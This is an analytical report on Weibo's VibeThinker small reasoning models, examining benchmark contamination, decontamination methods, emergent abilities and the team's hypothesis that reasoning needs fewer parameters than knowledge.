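Nuñez (2026) covered the model for VentureBeat in *Why Weibo's tiny VibeThinker-3B has the AI world arguing over benchmarks again*, two days after the report's date. A common worry about scores like these is contamination. If the test problems were in the training data, a model may reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out.

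The Qwen2.5 models may have memorized some benchmark problems. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a study in which researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, an older test, and the model completed the remaining text correctly for 54.6% of them. VibeThinker-1.5B was built from a smaller model in the same family, so its 95.0 on MATH-500 is weak evidence of reasoning. Xu and colleagues respond to such concerns by noting that their base model dates from September 2024, before the 2025 contests, and that it scored only 6.7 on AIME24, which doesn't look like memorization. These are good arguments about the base model, but they don't cover the post-training data, which the team assembled later, when the 2025 problems could already have been online.

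To decontaminate that data, the team relied mainly on 10-gram matching. After removing differences in punctuation and capitalization, they deleted any training example that shared a run of ten words or tokens with a test problem. They call this "semantic" decontamination, but it compares wording, not meaning. For example, "Find the number of positive integers less than 100" and "How many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are there" are the same problem but share no such run. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) cites earlier work that found this kind of filter often fails, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result about the method used, not as proof of clean data. The 3B model's data went through a similar word-matching filter. Some of that data consists of rewritten problems, so disguised copies of test problems are a real possibility, though nobody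 has shown that any got through.

Fresh problems are a better safeguard. Xu and colleagues tested the 3B model on eight LeetCode contests from April 25 to May 31, 2026. According to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, these contests took place after training ended. The model made four attempts at each of 32 problems, and 123 of the 128 submissions passed, or 96.1%. (The Decoder mistakenly reports 128 problems.) That was one more than GPT-5.2 and one fewer than Gemini 3 Flash, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128. Four of the five failures came in one contest, where seven other models also passed 12 of 16, so a single hard problem probably explains those four. The sample is small, but it's the best evidence that the model's skill at contest programming is real. There is no equally fresh test of its mathematics.

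### Teachers and narrow skills

Because the 3B model learned from solutions supplied by stronger models, its results show that 3 billion parameters are enough to hold these skills, but not that a small model could have reached the same level without that help. Raschka also notes that the report omits the total computing time and cost and lacks controlled tests of every training stage. Nobody outside Weibo can say how much of the gain came from MGPO and how much from the teachers' data.

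Users who tried the 3B model on other tasks were less impressed. In a discussion on WeiboAI's Hugging Face page, one user reported testing it on 80 small (3×3 and 4×4) logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, in which the solver works out from clues who owns what. The model gave a correct answer in the required format on the first try for 54 of them. Allowing retries and counting three answers that never came out in the right format, the user put its accuracy at 85%. That was similar to Qwen3.5-4B, even though the user ran Qwen in a compressed form that usually loses some accuracy. The model's large lead over Qwen3.5-4B in Weibo's own tests therefore didn't carry over to these puzzles, although a general reasoning ability should, since they have checkable answers and need little outside knowledge. One informal test of 80 puzzles is weak evidence, however.

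Another user on WeiboAI's page asked for Python code based on research papers and got far worse results than from Qwen3.5-4B. The team replied that the model is mainly meant for contest-style programming, not broader practical coding. They also said, in *Thought process Bug In LM-Studio*, that it always writes out its reasoning before answering and doesn't officially support tool calling, which lets a model run other software. On the Hugging Face page for *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, a user was more positive about the 1.5B model after having it write some algorithms, a task closer to its training, and found that it handled them very well for its size.

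## What has Zhang argued about large language models and scaling?

Zhang's clearest statement on scaling is in the VibeThinker-3B report of June 2026, which he wrote with eight colleagues. They propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis that a model needs few parameters to reason about problems with checkable answers, but many to hold broad knowledge of the world. Their own test scores only partly support it.

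Zhang's individual writing on language models is mostly on Zhihu. A 2018 essay traced the history of pretraining from word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) to BERT, a Google language model. In 2019 Zhang argued for the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's LLMs, over older designs. Two 2023 essays covered LLM technology after ChatGPT and emergent abilities. Zhang later wrote a reconstruction of how OpenAI's reasoning model o1 works (2024) and an essay on scaling after DeepSeek R1 (2025). These topics alone don't establish what Zhang concluded about each one, and the main arguments about emergence and o1 in this report are other researchers'. Zhang has no known writing on AI safety or governance.

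### Emergence and the choice of metric

The Weibo team's view of small models depends partly on whether reasoning appears only above a certain size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extending the trend from small models. The usual example is three-digit addition. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, models did it badly until they reached a certain scale, and then their scores jumped.

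In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues objected that many such jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose the answer to a problem has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is that probability raised to the tenth power:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
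| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If larger models improve steadily at getting each digit right, scores on a test that gives credit only for perfect answers will barely rise for a long time and then rise steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues instead gave partial credit, based on how many digits they would have to add, delete or change to correct the model's answer. By that measure, progress at addition was smooth, and they could use it to predict the jump in the all-or-nothing score.

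CSET points out two limits to this objection. An almost-right answer is often useless, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. The researchers also devised their smooth measures after the jumps had appeared, so it is unclear whether such measures could be used to forecast a new ability. The US House Science Committee nevertheless wrote that the 2023 paper had "debunked" the 2022 one. That was too strong, particularly because the 2022 paper had warned that all-or-nothing metrics can make gradual improvement look like emergence.

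Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many points during training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct choice, 0 for the others). A lower Brier score is better. On a question with four choices, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, and one that gives the correct choice 40% and the others 20% each scores 0.48. All three measures improved abruptly once the pretraining loss, the model's error at predicting text, fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also reports that training runs that differ only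 in their random starting point can produce two distinct groups of results. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

A threshold in loss favors small models more than a threshold in size does, because a small model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains on more or better data. The 2022 paper didn't claim that any ability requires a specific scale, and it allowed that models with better data might need fewer parameters. Much can also change at a fixed size, as with VibeThinker-1.5B, whose contest scores rose steeply through post-training alone.

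### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI named reinforcement learning as the main technique behind o1. OpenAI didn't publish a recipe others could follow. Anything more specific in an outside reconstruction, including Zhang's, is therefore an inference from o1's behaviour and other published research.

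Building a model that performs as well as o1 wouldn't confirm such a reconstruction. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained a model by supervised fine-tuning on answers they had collected from o1, and they report that it surpassed o1-preview, the first public version. Their model learned from finished reasoning, so its scores are weak evidence of how o1 acquired that reasoning.

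In the Weibo team's 2025 report on VibeThinker-1.5B, Xu and colleagues attribute o1's progress to reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning. They conclude that developers can now scale the computation used for reinforcement learning and for each answer, as well as the size of the model. On this view, a model can keep improving without getting bigger, which the team then tried to show.

### The compression-coverage hypothesis

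Xu and colleagues divide a model's capabilities into two kinds by how they use parameters. "Parameter-dense" capabilities, such as mathematics and programming, rely on searching for a solution, satisfying constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. These few procedures apply to a great many problems, so training can compress them into a compact "reasoning core". "Parameter-expansive" capabilities, such as general knowledge, depend on covering a vast number of separate facts and concepts, including rare ones.

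Long division, for example, fits on one page and works for any two numbers. A list of a million people's birthplaces needs a million entries, and learning the first half is little help with the second.

The team was less sure about general knowledge in the 2025 report. It wrote in the introduction that better methods can close the gap between small and large models in this area, but suggested in the evaluation section that small size may be an inherent limit. By June 2026 the team had concluded that it is. It now expects large models to remain the natural choice for broad knowledge and presents small ones as a complement, without claiming that a 3B model can replace a large general-purpose one.

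The 2025 report also calls for a re-evaluation of "Scaling Law assumptions". VibeThinker's results are evidence against the belief, which the team describes as an industry consensus, that strong reasoning requires an enormous model. They don't contradict scaling laws in the usual sense, because the model's contest scores come from specialised post-training, which those laws don't cover.

The team cares about this for two practical reasons, cost and access. Xu and colleagues estimate that a 1.5B model is 20 to 70 times cheaper to run than the leading large models, and say it could run on phones and in cars. They also argue that the emphasis on size has concentrated advanced research in a handful of companies. Many universities have capable researchers but lack the hardware to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and could contribute more if small models were competitive.

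### What the GPQA scores show

The team's main evidence about knowledge is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at PhD level. These scores come from its two reports:

| | Parameters | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Base model of VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5B | 16.4 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5B | 46.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 76.2 |
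| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 81.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106B | 75.0 |
| LongCat Flash | 560B | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.9 |

As the hypothesis predicts, VibeThinker-3B ties with DeepSeek V3.2 on the AIME26 mathematics contest but trails it by 12 points here, and Gemini 3 Pro by 22.

The effect of extra checking also supports the hypothesis, because checking can catch a slip in reasoning but can't supply a fact that the model never learned. The team's claim-checking procedure raises VibeThinker-3B's GPQA score only from 70.2 to 72.9, which removes 9% of its errors, while on the five mathematics tests it removes between 18% and 87% of the errors.

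However, size is a poor guide to the other scores in the table. Qwen3.5-4B has a billion more parameters than VibeThinker-3B but scores 6 points higher, and it beats GLM-4.5-Air, which is more than 25 times the size of Qwen3.5-4B. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, narrowly beats LongCat Flash, with 560 billion. Size seems to matter more for the highest scores. In the 2026 report, every model of known size that scored above 82 had at least 229 billion parameters.

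The rise from VibeThinker-1.5B to VibeThinker-3B doesn't settle the matter. With twice the parameters, the score rose 23.5 points on GPQA but also 38.9 on the HMMT25 mathematics contest, and the team changed the base model and the training data too. The 1.5B model's improvement over its own base on GPQA, from 16.4 to 46.7, is also hard to interpret. Random guessing among GPQA's four choices would score about 25, so the base model must often fail to give a valid answer. Part of the improvement probably comes from learning to give one.

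Two models of different sizes from the same family make a fairer comparison, because one developer trained both, probably in similar ways. The 2026 report includes two such pairs:

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 76.2 | 88.4 | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| HMMT25 | 73.8 | 94.8 | 76.7 | 90.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 48.7 | 80.9 | 61.9 | 75.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 62.0 | 83.6 | 61.0 | 81.9 |

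In both pairs, the larger model's lead is narrowest on GPQA, at 12 and 9 points, compared with 13 to 32 points on the mathematics and programming tests. The lead should be widest on GPQA if knowledge needs parameters much more than reasoning does. The larger models also reduce the error rate by a smaller proportion on GPQA than on any of the other three tests.

The team could reply that ordinary small models have never had enough training in reasoning, so their scores understate how well a small model can reason. VibeThinker-3B's large lead over Qwen3.5-4B on IMO-AnswerBench is strong evidence for that. But the same argument applies to knowledge. The team didn't train a 3B model as intensively on science as on mathematics and code, so a model of this size might be able to score well above 70.2.

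GPQA is also an imperfect test of knowledge, because its questions require reasoning as well as facts. Xu and colleagues list it under "Knowledge" in their tables but describe it in the text as a measure of "graduate-level scientific reasoning". A test of plain factual recall would better separate knowledge from reasoning.

### Other explanations for the gap

The choice of base model could explain part of the knowledge gap. Both VibeThinker models started from bases specialised in mathematics or code, and a model trained on relatively little biology will do badly at biology whatever its size. Xu and colleagues attribute the 1.5B model's weaker programming scores mainly to a base model trained on little code, and expect a better base to close much of that gap. They don't consider the same explanation for its GPQA score.

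Distillation from stronger models could explain much of VibeThinker-3B's success in mathematics and programming. That possibility weakens the case for small models as a separate path to frontier performance, because a large model may have to learn the skills first. Zeng and colleagues argue that the teacher's ability limits what a student model can gain by imitation. Reinforcement learning can take a student beyond that limit, but nobody outside Weibo can tell whether it did so for VibeThinker-3B, because the teachers' scores aren't known.

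VibeThinker-3B's unremarkable results on one user's logic puzzles also leave some doubt about whether it has a general "reasoning core" or a set of skills specific to contests. It did better on IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys explicit constraints in a request, scoring 74.5 against 70.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 60.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. But the last stage of its training rewarded it for following such constraints, so the score is another result of targeted training and weak evidence of transfer.

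Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training models of several sizes on the same data with the same method, then measuring reasoning and factual recall separately. If the team is right, reasoning scores should level off at a fairly small size while recall keeps improving.
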